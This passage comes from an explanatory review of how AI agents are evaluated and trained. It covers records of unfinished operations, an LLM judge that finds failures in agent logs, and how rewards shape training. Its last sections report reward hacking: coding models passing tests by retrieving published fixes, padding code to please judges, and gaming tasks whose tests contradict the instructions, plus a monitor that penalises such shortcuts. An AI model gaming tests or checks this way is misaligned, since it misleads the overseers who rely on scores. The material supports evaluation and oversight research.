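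They also reviewed the public documentation of ten benchmarks. Six, including OSWorld and WebArena, didn't explain what happens to unfinished operations before scoring. τ-bench and ToolSandbox don't have this problem because their simulated tools finish each change before returning a result.

Casheekar and Tangirala propose an "open-effects record" that lists every operation or resource that may still matter after the run. Each entry gives an identifier, such as a job number, and the status when the agent stopped. The evaluator follows up each entry and reports the outcome as unresolved until no remaining entry could change it. An overseer could use the same list when stopping a run early. Waiting to see whether the overnight refund goes through would let the harm occur, so the overseer would need to cancel it and have the payment service confirm that it can no longer go through.

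### Finding out what went wrong afterwards

At Huawei, an agent that investigates faults in a cloud platform completes hundreds of runs a day, each with several dozen steps. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built LiteTrajEval to review this volume of finished runs, and describe it in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*. Fixed rules label the output of each step as normal, a warning or an error. The system then shortens the log to a set length, keeping more of the suspicious steps. A language model reads the shortened log once and lists the steps where the run may have failed.

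They tested it on 73 failed runs, in which people had already marked the failures. The detection rate is the share of runs in which it reported at least one problem:

| What examined the run | Multi-agent tasks (44 runs) | τ-bench shop tasks (29 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Step status only | 56.8% | 31.0% |
| Judge: DeepSeek-v3.2 | 95.4% | 72.4% |
| Judge: DeepSeek-v4-flash | 100% | 82.7% |
| Judge: GPT-5-mini | 97.7% | 89.6% |

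An overseer who looks only for error messages would therefore miss more than two thirds of the failures on the shop tasks. In one such failure, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose but keep the rest of the order. The agent wrongly believed it could cancel a single item, and cancelled the whole order. The call worked as designed, so it returned no error.

The high rates in the lower rows are harder to interpret. Every run in the test had failed, so the test could not measure false alarms, and a program that reported a problem in every run would score 100%. False alarms are a practical concern because some of the judges Shen and colleagues tested often marked mistakes in successful runs.

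Phan and colleagues also checked whether the reported steps were in the right place. With GPT-5-mini as judge, 83.1% of the marked failures in the flagged multi-agent runs had at least one reported step within three steps of them, as did 82.1% in the shop runs. Reporting several steps makes a match more likely. In the garden hose example, the judge listed steps 31, 33 and 35, and the human annotator had marked step 33. A match also shows only that the judge agreed with the annotator.

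Reviewing all 73 runs with GPT-5-mini cost about 42 cents, so a company can afford to review every run. But nobody has labelled the steps in Huawei's production runs. Phan and colleagues report only that the steps the system picked out there seemed plausible on inspection.

### When a measure becomes a training target

Developers also use these measures as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model tries a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Training a model on a measure can change what a high score on it means.

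Matching a reference rewards imitation, and ordinary on-path training hardly improved live success in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Reference matching is still used in *MATCH* (2026), which rewards a model for tool calls that agree with a reference sequence. It neither rewards nor penalises extra calls, so an unwanted second refund would not lower an agent's reward.

In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards by training Qwen3-8B with each. Their own reward, also called TIER, checks whether tool calls are correctly formatted, match the tools' specifications and run, and whether the final answer is correct. The table groups tasks by the number of dependent tool calls they required and gives the share solved in each group.

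| Reward | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 4 calls | 5 calls | 6 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a reference | 90.0% | 14.7% | 17.3% | 24.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Format and final answer | 94.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TIER without the test that calls run | 95.2% | 14.7% | 20.0% | 22.2% | 0% | 0% |
| TIER | 99.4% | 97.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Rewarding only the final answer fails because the model hardly ever earns the reward on longer tasks. Kulkarni and colleagues blame the failure of reference matching on its penalties for valid alternatives. The third row casts doubt on that explanation, because its reward uses no reference and gives almost the same results as reference matching. The experiment shows that a model can learn long tasks without a reference, but it doesn't measure how much harm the matching did.

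*EnvFactory* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its reward adds a score for matching the reference to a score for the final database, then subtracts a penalty for length. Among runs with the right end state, the matching score can still be higher for the wrong run. For example, it would be higher for Run 4, which skips the policy check, than for Run 3, which takes a valid shortcut.

Outcome checks reward any behavior that passes them. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes coding models that learned to pass software tests by shortcuts, such as finding the published fix instead of working one out. One model retrieved such material in 4.3% of runs, and those runs passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all runs. Training on test results alone therefore reinforces such shortcuts.

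The team then trained a model with a monitor that examined each run's commands, network access and edits, and reduced the reward for suspected shortcuts. A reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts during training and added them to the monitor's list. These are the averages over three versions of SWE-bench, with the first row calculated from the other two:

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
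|---|---|---|
| All runs that passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed with a suspected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The model trained without the monitor looks better if judged only by its test results. The 0.6% may be too low because the monitor used in training also produced that figure. If a model had learned a shortcut that wasn't on the monitor's list, the monitor wouldn't have counted it.

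Model judges and partial credit create similar incentives. The Qwen Team found that models trained with a judge that scored source code and screenshots wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores. The problem didn't occur with a judge that operated the finished web page. Kulkarni and colleagues had to weight the final answer much more heavily than the other parts of their reward, because with a lower weight the model learned to make valid calls that led to wrong answers.

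Tasks that have no honest solution can expose shortcuts that a monitor's list doesn't cover. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by gaming them. The researchers first gave versions of gpt-oss-20b "character training", which is meant to instil stable values, and then rewarded them in coding environments that could be gamed. The character training didn't stop them from gaming the new tasks. An overseer can't assume that good values instilled earlier will survive a badly chosen reward, and needs at least one check that played no part in the training.
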